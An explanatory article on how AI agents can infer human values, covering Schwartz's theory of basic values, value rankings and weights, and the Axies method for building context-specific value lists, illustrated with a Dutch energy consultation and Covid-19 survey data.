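# How AI agents can learn human values from text and behaviour

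## What does it mean for an agent to learn a person's values?

Value inference is the process of finding out which values matter to a group of people, how each person ranks them, and what ranking could represent the group. A value here is an abstract ideal, such as fairness or safety, that a person treats as a reason for choices and opinions. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study this process because an AI agent, a program that makes decisions or acts on people's behalf, needs some account of what those people care about, and hardly anyone can write a full one. Much of the theory comes from social psychology, and the methods for inferring values from text, choices and conversation come mostly from computer science.

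In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents about energy policy, partly to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options. On average, they gave 29 points to the municipality taking the lead, 22 to residents doing it themselves, 15 to large-scale generation in a few places, 13 to energy storage, 9 to leaving things to the market and 5 to becoming a major supplier for the rest of the country.

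An AI agent advising the municipality based on these answers could recommend the option with the most points, but it would have no information about why residents gave those points, so it couldn't predict what they would think of a seventh option or a change to an existing one. The participants' own explanations help. After dividing their points, 876 participants gave 3,229 reasons in total, and four annotators marked the values in them. They marked leadership, meaning clarity about who takes charge, 458 times, 349 of them for the municipality-led option. They marked cost-effectiveness 509 times, in support of every option, from 58 times for the major-supplier plan to 102 for the market. A resident who mostly wants the money well spent might therefore give points to any of the six. If such a resident had chosen the municipality-led plan and it turned out to be expensive, they would probably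 drop it, while a neighbour who had chosen it for its clear leadership might still support it.

To serve the residents, the agent has to learn which considerations matter to them, how much weight each resident gives each consideration, and how to combine their answers. It also needs to know how well any given plan would serve each consideration.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

Writers on AI are often unclear about what they want an agent to learn. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, and found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It proposes distinguishing the three concepts by how general each one is.

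Care for nature and the Frisian landscape is a value, and it applies to a new road or a holiday park as much as to wind turbines. A goal applies a value to a particular situation, for instance keeping turbines off the horizon of one lake. A preference ranks options, as when a resident gives storage 40 points and large-scale generation 10. A norm is a rule about what people may or must do, such as a ban on building turbines within a kilometre of a village. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates this field, distinguishes values from norms in the same way in *Understanding values* (2022), where he says that norms usually concern specific actions or situations, while values apply across them.

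Values and preferences are linked many-to-many, so an agent cannot simply infer one from the other. The one-kilometre ban could protect the landscape, people's sleep or the price of their houses. Liscio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy-maker should want to know people's values as well as their preferences, because values tend to stay stable and so can inform later decisions about options that nobody has yet thought of. By contrast, Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, stress that values shift with culture and experience, and that behaviour also shapes values. The two positions are compatible if values change slowly compared with the decisions at hand, but an agent that advised a town for twenty years would have to check whether the residents' values had changed.

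### Value systems

Two people can agree on a list of values and still disagree about most policies because they rank those values differently. A person's value system is the order or weight they give to the values. Liscio and colleagues (2024) define it formally as a pair ⟨V, R⟩, where V is a set of values and R is a ranking of them. The ranking must be total, meaning that the person ranks any two values as either equal or one above the other. It must also be transitive, so that someone who ranks landscape above cost and cost above leadership also ranks landscape above leadership. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that a person may find two values impossible to compare, but they use total rankings as a starting point because partial rankings are hard to combine fairly.

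A ranking gives the order and leaves out the distances. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use weights instead. Each value *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and the score of a course of action is the weighted sum

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*a*ₘ,

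where *a*ᵢ says how well the action accords with value *i*.

Two people can rank their values in the same order and still prefer different options, because they give those values different weights. Suppose a wind park scores 0.9 on cost-effectiveness, 0.1 on landscape and 0.2 on self-determination, while a scheme for resident-owned rooftop panels scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. A resident with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 prefers the panels, which total 0.62 against 0.52 for the wind park. A neighbour with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 prefers the wind park, which totals about 0.75 against 0.49 for the panels. Adding up weighted scores also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another, which is not true for someone who would refuse to spoil the landscape whatever the benefits.

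The scores *a*ᵢ in the example were simply given, but in practice somebody has to supply them. A grounding is a rule that specifies how far an option or action promotes a named value in a given domain. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe a case from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a mutual-aid community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. Volunteers who supported older people rejected that definition because the older people mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. To these volunteers, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the helpers. An agent that ranked fairness first but used the single mothers' grounding would have judged the older people to be acting unfairly.

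### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Most of the papers in McKinlay and colleagues' review take their idea of a value from Schwartz, who describes values as beliefs bound up with feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply across situations and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. Each person ranks them by importance, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides what the person does. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of this in everyday decisions. They tend to become aware of a value when an action would serve it at the expense of another they cherish.

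Schwartz looked for values that people in every society would recognise. He derived ten from three requirements that all humans face: their needs as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the ten into nineteen.

| Value | What a person who holds it seeks | Values in the refined list |
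|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independence in thinking and acting | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
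| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping up the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The rows follow the order of Schwartz's circle of values, in which universalism, at the bottom of the table, sits next to self-direction, at the top, and conformity and tradition share one wedge. One act can serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying an authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. The conflicts fall into two broad oppositions, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition),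 and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. People still pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

An agent can use the circle to make educated guesses about values a person has not mentioned. For example, strong evidence that a resident cares about tradition is also weak evidence that novelty for its own sake will not appeal to them.

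The boundaries between the values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours, which people can divide into few or many. Finer divisions sometimes matter a good deal, because a single value such as "security" can hide differences within it. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict it at all.

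To test the nineteen values, the team gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. Statistical analysis distinguished all nineteen, and their order around the circle largely matched the prediction. The results support the structure of the theory, but they provide little evidence of how any nation ranks the values, because the team used convenience samples and about two thirds of the participants were university students. Some positions on the circle are also uncertain, since benevolence and universalism had swapped places in about half of the earlier samples that used one of Schwartz's questionnaires.

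Tzeng and Dignum consider the theory a good starting point, but warn that it may overstate how universal values are and that its values are usually too abstract to connect directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory because it is good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both argue from self-transcendence, so knowing how highly either of them ranks that value would not help an agent predict which side they take. This is one reason some researchers prefer lists of values drawn up for a single context, with entries such as landscape preservation.

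### The three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the field's usual way of dividing up the task of learning people's values. The method starts from behavioural data, meaning both what people do, such as choosing between options, and how they justify it. Three processes follow, each using the output of the one before.

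Value identification turns a group's behavioural data into a list of values. In Súdwest-Fryslân, annotators read people's stated reasons, marked keywords related to values, and agreed on a list of 18 values. For their experiments, the researchers kept only the five values with at least 250 mentions: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

Value estimation uses the value list and one person's behaviour to infer that person's value system. For a resident of the town, the input is how the resident divided the 100 points and any reasons they gave in writing, and the output is a ranking of the five values.

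Value aggregation combines all the individual value systems into one that represents the group, or into several if people fall into distinct camps, because a compromise between two camps may not describe anyone's values.

An error at one step of this chain affects the steps after it. A resident whose main concern was one of the thirteen discarded values still receives a ranking of the other five, and the ranking doesn't show that this concern is missing. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* illustrates the problem with an imaginary citizen, Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from that of her society. The list may lack something she cares about, or the program may have misread her behaviour. Amber may also dispute that she differs from society, in which case the program could have combined people's rankings badly. Each explanation would require the agent to redo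 a different step, and the agent cannot tell which one is right without asking her, so the paper treats value inference as work that people and programs have to do together.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that none of the scheme's three steps establishes a grounding. An agent could correctly estimate that a resident puts the landscape first and still not know whether that resident would think a field of solar panels behind a hedge spoils it.

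### Why a questionnaire is not enough

The obvious way for an agent to learn how people rank values is to ask them, as psychologists have long done. On the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from −1 to 7, where −1 means they oppose the value and 0 means it does not matter to them. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. Each item briefly describes a person's aims or wishes, and respondents mark how similar that person is to them. Researchers then infer the respondents' values from the people they say they resemble.

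*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* argues against relying on value surveys, and one reason it gives is that the answers are hypothetical and may not match what people do. The paper cites an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues that compared hypothetical judgement with real behaviour in trolley-style dilemmas, where a person can harm one individual to spare several. This evidence is indirect, since a moral dilemma is not a value survey, but the same concern applies to surveys because a respondent can rate "protecting nature" highly without having to pay a higher energy bill.

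The answers are also incomplete. Respondents can rate only the values that experts put on the form, and they may not have ready answers even for those. Schwartz himself holds that people are seldom aware of their values until those values conflict, and McKinlay and colleagues report that people struggle to express values without concrete examples.

The most serious problem for an agent is probably that general values are detached from the situation. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, observe that someone might generally value freedom over safety but reverse the order in a pandemic. A defender of Schwartz could reply that the person's underlying ranking has not changed, and that the pandemic has merely made safety relevant where it was not before. This dispute matters for psychology but changes little for the agent, because on either account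 it cannot predict the choice from a general ranking without also knowing which values the situation makes relevant. In the energy case, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues conjecture that laypeople would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that decision-makers would learn more from the answer.

Boyd and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, found some evidence that values drawn from what people write freely, such as Facebook status messages, cover real-world behaviour better than values drawn from questionnaires.

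Questionnaires still have strengths. Because everyone answers the same items, researchers can compare people, groups and countries more easily than they could using reasons that each person phrased in their own way. Questionnaires are also short enough for very large surveys. The European Social Survey (2023), for example, documents a human values scale built from 21 items, with results from six national samples. The general values that questionnaires measure predict broad tendencies, such as openness to immigration and political activism. A municipality could use a questionnaire to learn at little cost whether its residents lean towards change or conservation, but not where to put the turbines.

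### Describing values and deciding what to do

Suppose the agent completes all three steps and finds that most residents put cost-effectiveness first. It has learned a fact about the residents, but it can't determine from ranking data alone, however much it collects, whether the municipality ought to build the cheapest plan over the objections of a village that would have to look at it every day.

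Liscio and colleagues (2024) place value estimation within descriptive ethics, the study of which principles people live by, and distinguish it from normative theories such as utilitarianism, which prescribe how people should act. Identification and aggregation, the other parts of value inference, also describe what people value. Deciding which values an AI system should follow is part of what McKinlay and colleagues call normative alignment. They found far less work on this than on the technical problem of getting the system to follow those values.

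Aggregating many rankings into one requires someone to choose a rule. The rule might stay close to the majority, for example, or keep the most dissatisfied resident from being too far from the result. Tzeng and Dignum consider this a normative choice that better optimisation cannot settle.

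## Which values should be on the list, and who should draw it up?

Before anyone can rank values, someone has to choose which ones the agent will consider. A concern missing from the list, such as house prices in Súdwest-Fryslân, can't affect the ranking. The people who draw up the list have to decide how general its entries should be and where to get them. Possible sources include a theory, official documents, the residents themselves or a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it.

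### The case for a general list

A general list, such as Schwartz's ten values, makes it possible to compare what people value across subjects and countries. A municipality that used different lists for energy policy and parking could not easily tell whether residents wanted the same thing in both debates. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, on each of Schwartz's ten values and grouped people with similar scores into five types. The rarest type, about 10.5% of people, scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The proportions of the five types differed between countries, which could not have been discovered with a separate list for each country.

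A general list also saves work, because researchers can reuse it for new topics. *ValueCompass* (2024) compared people with language models across a range of social and cultural scenarios, and used the same 56 values from Schwartz's research for every topic. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other to study the values of language models.

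*The advantages of context specific language models* (2024) favours building models for particular communities, but warns that tying values entirely to a context leaves people with no independent standard when they disagree about them. Local lists of values can also become too narrow, because contexts contain narrower contexts. A list for energy policy could become a list for wind turbines, and then for turbines near one lake. Its entries would then be little more than opinions about those turbines and no use for anything else.

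### The case for a list made for one context

One argument for a context-specific list is that some general values are barely relevant to a given agent's work. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values*, imagine an AI agent that books travel. Of Schwartz's ten values, security and hedonism matter to its work, but power hardly does. Security also means different things at different times. During a pandemic a car is safer because it avoids crowds, while at other times public transport is safer because it has fewer accidents. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling who collects and passes on one's data, and a list made for social media can define it in the second sense.

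A defender of general lists could argue that these examples call for better groundings, not new values. This works for travel safety, where the agent could keep "security" and learn a separate rule for what counts as safe during a pandemic. It is less convincing for energy policy, where one general value may cover several considerations that residents would trade against each other. For example, someone might accept a spoiled view to make the town less dependent on outside suppliers, but the agent can't record that trade-off if its list puts both considerations under one value.

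Liscio makes the most detailed case for local lists in a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024). In the propositions attached to the thesis, Liscio claims that decision-support systems require context-specific values, and that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. If the second claim is right, an agent cannot simply look up a general ranking it collected beforehand.

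General lists may also miss part of what people say. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) took 588 morals that people had drawn from stories and used two language models to identify which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the morals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned none to 4.8%. These results differ too much to show how much the list leaves out.

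Some researchers keep familiar values and adapt them. *LKValues* (2026) built a test of language models around Sri Lankan values, keeping those that a majority of its survey sample endorsed. Many of them, including justice, respect, family and tolerance, would fit almost any country. *LKValues* acknowledges this and says that it tests how a value applies in Sri Lanka, not whether it exists only there. It also acknowledges that majority endorsement can hide the priorities of smaller groups. This is a serious drawback for an agent, since a value that only a minority holds may explain why that minority objects to a plan.

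### Earlier ways of drawing up a list

The oldest approach relies on experts. Schwartz is one of many psychologists who have written inventories of values. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collected 44 of these inventories and counted 453 values and related traits in them. Experts also draw on official documents. *ABench* (2026) chose 16 core values from published official frameworks and sociological literature, then divided them into 158 more specific ones. A list made this way reflects the priorities of whoever wrote the documents. The core values in *ABench* include dedication, civility and harmony, none of which appears by name among Schwartz's ten.

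Value Sensitive Design, proposed by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues, brings in the people a technology will affect. Its methods help designers find out whose values are at stake, describe those values and deal with conflicts between them. Designers begin with a general set of values, then use exercises such as scenarios and prompt cards to learn which matter to stakeholders. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) reports that in practice the approach does not easily capture values that depend on the situation, gives little help when values conflict, and has no mechanism for tracking values as they change.

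A more basic criticism is that asking stakeholders for their values does not separate genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) attributes this argument to the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, who wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory to distinguish the two. The criticism matters most if the designer treats the list as a statement of what is right. It matters less if an agent only has to predict what a resident will object to, because even a whim can help with that prediction as long as the resident still holds it.

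When people name values themselves, they tend to mix general and specific ones. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants considered which values were at risk when language models assist with research. They repeatedly named scientific integrity and the reliability of research, and less often replicability or intellectual humility. They also named sustainability, care and respect, which they wanted to uphold well beyond that setting. A rule that admits only context-specific values would exclude some of the values they named.

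Researchers have also built lists of values from the words of large numbers of people. Wilson and colleagues (2018) built on Boyd and colleagues' work on freely written text. Their procedure uses the judgements of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to arrange values in a hierarchy. The data come from ordinary people, but the aim is still a general list.

### How Axies works

Axies is a method for listing the values relevant to a particular context. A program selects texts written by the people concerned, and a few annotators infer values from them.

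The method starts with a corpus, a collection of opinions on one subject in which people state or imply their values. In a Dutch survey about lifting Covid-19 restrictions, one participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness and isolation were "a bigger killer than Corona". An annotator can infer that this participant cares about mental health, even though they didn't name it as a value.

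The annotators turn such inferences into a list of values. Each value has a name, keywords that tie it to the context, and a defining goal that explains what holding the value means there. For mental health in the pandemic, the keywords included loneliness and stress, and the goal was to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone. Nobody can read 60,000 opinions, so the program tries to pick a small, varied selection. To measure how alike two texts are, it uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts a word or sentence into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

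The values that an annotator writes down need vectors too. If a value *v* has the name *n* and the keywords *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, and *M* is the function that turns text into a vector, then

*M*(*v*) = [*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)] / ‖*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)‖.

The program adds the vectors for a value's name and all its keywords, then divides the sum by its length, so that every value has a vector of length 1. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, the vectors for "landscape" and its one keyword, "view", might be (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (1.4, 1.4), which has a length of about 1.98, so the value's vector is about (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two words' vectors.

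This formula gives each keyword the same weight as the value's name, so a long list of loosely chosen keywords can distort the value's meaning. In the Covid-19 context, one group's value of "control" ended up with more than twenty keywords, including "traffic", "difficult" and "solutions".

**Choosing the next opinion.** The program then applies a rule called Farthest First Traversal. For each unread opinion, it measures the distance to the closest item among the opinions that anyone in the group has already seen and the values that this annotator has already written down. It shows the annotator the opinion with the largest such distance. Suppose an annotator has read about loneliness and written down a value about the economy. If an unread opinion about lonely grandparents is 0.1 from the nearest of these, one about bankrupt shops is 0.2, and one about singing in church is 0.7, the program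 shows the one about church.

The program keeps a single record of the opinions shown to the group, so the annotators see little of the same material and together cover more of the corpus. The rule also favours unusual opinions, so a rare concern is more likely to reach an annotator than in a random sample. But it will also tend to pick out garbled or off-topic texts, and the annotators get little sense of how common each concern is.

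After reading an opinion, the annotator can add a value, change an existing one or move on. When the annotator names a value, the program suggests the five words most similar to the name as keywords. A chart shows a bar for each opinion. The bar's length shows the distance at which the program found the opinion, and its colour shows what the annotator did. A long run of opinions that prompt no changes suggests the list is stable, but the annotator decides when to stop. Annotators who are unhappy with a value can ask for unread opinions close to it and use them to improve the wording.

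**Merging the lists.** In the second phase, consolidation, the annotators combine their lists and compare the values two at a time. Forty values make 780 pairs, so the order matters. The program starts with the most similar pair, whose values are the most likely to be the same. The annotator who wrote each value explains it to the others and can call up the opinions that inspired it. The group then merges the two values, rewords one or both to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged. If the group leaves them unchanged, the program does not show that pair again.

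When the annotators think the list needs no more work, they check each value against Schwartz's description of what a value is. They skip his requirement that values apply across situations, because the method aims for situation-specific values. Finally, they write the defining goals.

### Two groups, two contexts

*Axies*, the first paper on the method, appeared in 2021 and tested it with 60 people. A later extension raised the number to 80 and added a comparison with Schwartz's ten values. Liscio describes the full set of experiments in the thesis.

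Six annotators, all researchers or students working on topics related to values, formed two groups of three. Each group drew up one list for Covid-19 measures and another for energy policy. The Covid-19 corpus held 59,461 opinions from a national survey in spring 2020, and the energy corpus held 3,221 opinions from the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation. The team machine-translated both from Dutch because some annotators did not read it.

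Exploration took an average of about 70 minutes per person. One annotator listed 6 values from the energy opinions and another listed 19, so individuals differ in how finely they divide the same material. Merging the lists took each group between 105 and 120 minutes per context. The first group reduced its energy values from 40 to 14, and the second from 37 to 13.

| Context | Group | Final list, in alphabetical order |
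|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 1 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
| Covid-19 | 2 | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy | 1 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
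| Energy | 2 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

Some of these entries are beliefs about the situation that people give as reasons, rather than abstract ideals. The second group defined "inevitability" as realising that action is necessary even when it goes against one's preferences, and "acceptance of misbehaviour" as accepting that people might not follow the measures. These beliefs may help an agent understand a resident, but it would be odd for the agent to try to promote them.

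Two graduate students in technology and policy rated all 57 values, including Schwartz's ten, in random order and without knowing which list each one came from. For each context, they rated from 1 to 5 how much knowing citizens' preferences about the value would help a policy-maker. In the energy context, the values made for energy scored much higher than Schwartz's, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.92. Cliff's delta is the chance that a value picked at random from one list outscores one picked from the other, minus the chance of the reverse, so the energy values nearly always scored higher.

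In the Covid-19 context, the advantage over Schwartz's list was smaller (0.66) and only just statistically significant. The pandemic affected almost every part of life, so a list about life in general suited it fairly well. A list made for the other context did no better than Schwartz's. Raters tended to score the energy values below his for Covid-19 decisions, although that difference could have been chance, and they scored the Covid-19 values about as low as his for energy decisions. A few values, most clearly fairness, were useful in both contexts.

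For the remaining tests, the team hired crowd workers. Of the 115 who finished, 72 passed enough attention checks to be included. Each worker saw one list of values and one context. They rated how clear each value was and how easily they could tell the values apart, again from 1 to 5, and then marked the values in a set of opinions.

| List | Number of values | Mean clarity | Mean distinctness of pairs |
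|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 11 | 4.47 | 3.71 |
| Covid-19, group 2 | 9 | 4.34 | 3.61 |
| Energy, group 1 | 14 | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| Energy, group 2 | 13 | 4.29 | 3.63 |
| Schwartz | 10 | 4.58 | 3.76 |

Schwartz's list was the clearest. Its lead over the energy lists was large and statistically significant, but its lead over the Covid-19 lists could have been due to chance. Decades of refinement probably helped Schwartz's list, and the energy values may have been less clear because they are specialised. "Distrust" was the only entry to average below 3 for clarity. A reader could not guess from its name that its goal was for governments and large companies not to be in charge of solving citizens' problems.

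The lists did not differ significantly in how distinct their values were. Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values on his circle will look alike, and workers rated the neighbours conformity and tradition 1.67 out of 5 for distinctness. They gave 5 to conformity and self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the circle.

To test whether the two groups had found the same values for a context, the team checked whether workers attached values from the two lists to the same opinions. For any two values, it divided the number of opinions marked with both by the number marked with at least one. Every value overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list. Some overlapping values had similar names, such as economic prosperity and economic security. Others corresponded to several values, as when the second group's fairness was spread across the first group's equal opportunities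 and regional benefits.

The evidence for consistency is weaker than it sounds, because a single shared opinion is enough to produce some overlap, and the team did not test consistency statistically. The lists also differ in ways that could matter. From the same energy opinions, the second group made "free market economy" a value, while the first group put "not leave it to the market" among the keywords of distrust. The second group recorded some suspicion of wealthy companies, but under local benefit. An agent with the first list could easily represent a resident who wants to keep big business out, but would struggle to represent one who trusts the market. An agent with the second list would have the opposite difficulty.

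### How much annotators agree

If annotators use a list of values differently, an agent will learn something different from each annotator's labels. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer, but it overstates agreement when a value is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark landscape preservation in 10% of opinions and give the same answer on 90% of all opinions. If they had marked opinions at random at those rates, both would have said yes in 1% of cases and no in 81%, so they would still have agreed 82% of the time.

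Kappa corrects for this. With *P* as the observed agreement and *P*ₑ as the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

In the example, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative number means less than chance. The Axies experiments used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, because three workers marked each opinion.

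Workers agreed more when they used the Axies lists than when they used Schwartz's, and the difference was statistically significant in both contexts, but agreement was still low. Liscio's figures for the individual values average 0.13 and 0.25 for the two Covid-19 Axies lists and 0.16 and 0.23 for the two energy lists. Schwartz's values averaged 0.06 for Covid-19 and 0.10 for energy. By the thesis's labels, agreement was at least "fair" for 21 of the 47 Axies values, compared with 2 of the 20 results for Schwartz's values.

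Agreement varied widely between values, which the averages don't show. Landscape preservation and economic security both scored 0.63, while equality scored 0.08 and autonomy in the Covid-19 context was at chance level for both groups. Workers seem to agree most about values with an obvious vocabulary, such as money or scenery, and least about ideals that a writer can invoke without naming. Some values came up too rarely for a reliable figure.

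Workers also applied the Axies values more often. The numbers of opinions marked with each value added up to 238 and 172 for the two Covid-19 lists, but only 113 for Schwartz's. List length can't fully explain the difference. A longer list offers more chances to find a match, but the list that produced 172 had nine values and Schwartz's has ten.

The comparison favours Axies in one respect, because the annotators built their lists from the same corpora that supplied the test opinions, while Schwartz developed his without data such as the Frisian energy survey. Opinions from a later consultation on the same subject would have made a harder test.

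Annotators can agree much more often on Schwartz's values under other conditions. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts describing situations. Using a guide with definitions and examples, they had to choose exactly one of the ten values as the main one in each text. Two people labelled each text, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.58). But language models had constructed the texts and their intended labels, so the values were probably easier to spot than in a resident's hurried comment. The low figures for Schwartz's list in the Axies study therefore reflect the workers' task and training as well as the list.

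### Whose list is it?

Axies uses evidence from citizens, but six annotators drew up the lists. All six were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were aged between 20 and 35. They interpreted citizens' comments, such as a Frisian pensioner's complaint about windmills, without asking the citizens whether the interpretations were right. Graduate students, rather than the officials who would have to use the lists, judged them useful for policy. Crowd workers, most of whom lived in Europe but not necessarily in the Netherlands, judged whether the values were clear but not whether the lists were complete.

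These are limits of the experiments more than of the method, since a municipality could recruit residents as annotators. It would need to give them some help, because reflecting on values does not come naturally to most people and residents, unlike the six annotators, may not already know what researchers mean by a value.

The program's contribution is also unknown. No group drew up a list without it, so the experiments can't show whether Farthest First Traversal finds more values than a random selection of opinions would, or whether it saves time. There is some reason to doubt that the program helps with merging, since Liscio and colleagues report that annotators often looked at a proposed pair and did nothing, and sometimes gave up on the suggestions and chose pairs by hand. They propose limiting the influence of keywords on a value's vector, which would address the problem with "control"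 and its twenty-odd keywords.

Someone has to define the context before any of this begins. The Covid-19 corpus contained opinions from the general public, so its list may not suit health-care workers, who faced the same measures from a different position. In both surveys, participants were explaining their choices among options that a government had given them. A resident who thought the town should simply use less energy had no option to attach that reason to, and annotators can't list a concern that never enters the corpus, however carefully they read.

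### Language models as authors

A language model can read every opinion in a corpus, so nobody has to choose a sample. Several recent projects use models for parts of the work that Axies gives to people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) built a list of the values that people and language models express when they justify moral judgements. It ran all the justifications through a model trained to extract values, converted the resulting phrases into embeddings, and used a clustering program to group phrases that lay close together, which produced 60 values. Four out of five annotators proposed the same final list. This is a good sign that people found the groups sensible, though approving a draft is easier than producing one. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) likewise built a hierarchy of values from real conversations with a language model.

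Psychologists have long built lists of values from vocabulary, a method called the psycho-lexical approach. They collect words for values from dictionaries, remove synonyms and obscure terms, ask people to rate themselves and others on the remaining words, and use statistics to find a few underlying factors. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to overcome the method's weaknesses, including the manual labour and the difficulty of adapting a finished list to a new context. The resulting system has five factors, but it is designed to describe the values of language models and may not suit people.

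Models seem able to judge how values relate to each other, which merging requires. Ren and colleagues asked six models which values belong together and which value a statement expresses. With enough context and good prompts, the models matched psychologists' established conclusions more than 80% of the time. The best of those models, GPT-4 Turbo, is now far behind the state of the art, so current ones would probably do better. But matching published theory is easier than drawing up a list for a new subject, because the models may have been trained on the theory.

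The closest comparisons with human work come from thematic analysis, a method in which researchers label interview passages with short descriptions, called codes, and group the codes into themes. The steps resemble those of Axies, though the codes need not be values. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators compared human and model codes without knowing which were which, and preferred the model's 61% of the time. The paper suggests that readability and polish may explain this preference. The evaluators described the model's codes as concise and well formulated, and credited the human codes with thematic depth.

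*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that its model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst. A model that did the same with the energy opinions might merge landscape preservation and sustainability into "environment". The agent could then no longer represent a resident who objects to wind turbines because they spoil the view.

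The amount of merging also depends on the user's instructions. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a model told to merge only highly similar value labels reduced 3,302 labels to 2,940. The Axies groups, who discussed every merger, reduced their lists by about two thirds. Some labels in *Brief explorations*, such as "legal justice", were hard to interpret, and researchers had to read the attached questions to work out what they covered. The defining goal that Axies requires for every value would have made this clear.

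Language models may also steer a list towards values that theorists already recognise. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9% of the morals that people wrote, but in only 2.6% of those that models wrote. A model that rewrites residents' reasons before extracting values could therefore lose whatever does not fit the standard categories. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also repeats a warning that lists built from data can reproduce the cultural and social biases in a model's training text.

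Repeating the process would not reveal such a bias. In a small test, the University of Helsinki's *Poking the LLMs* found that a model's value labels were very consistent from run to run but far from the ones people had given.

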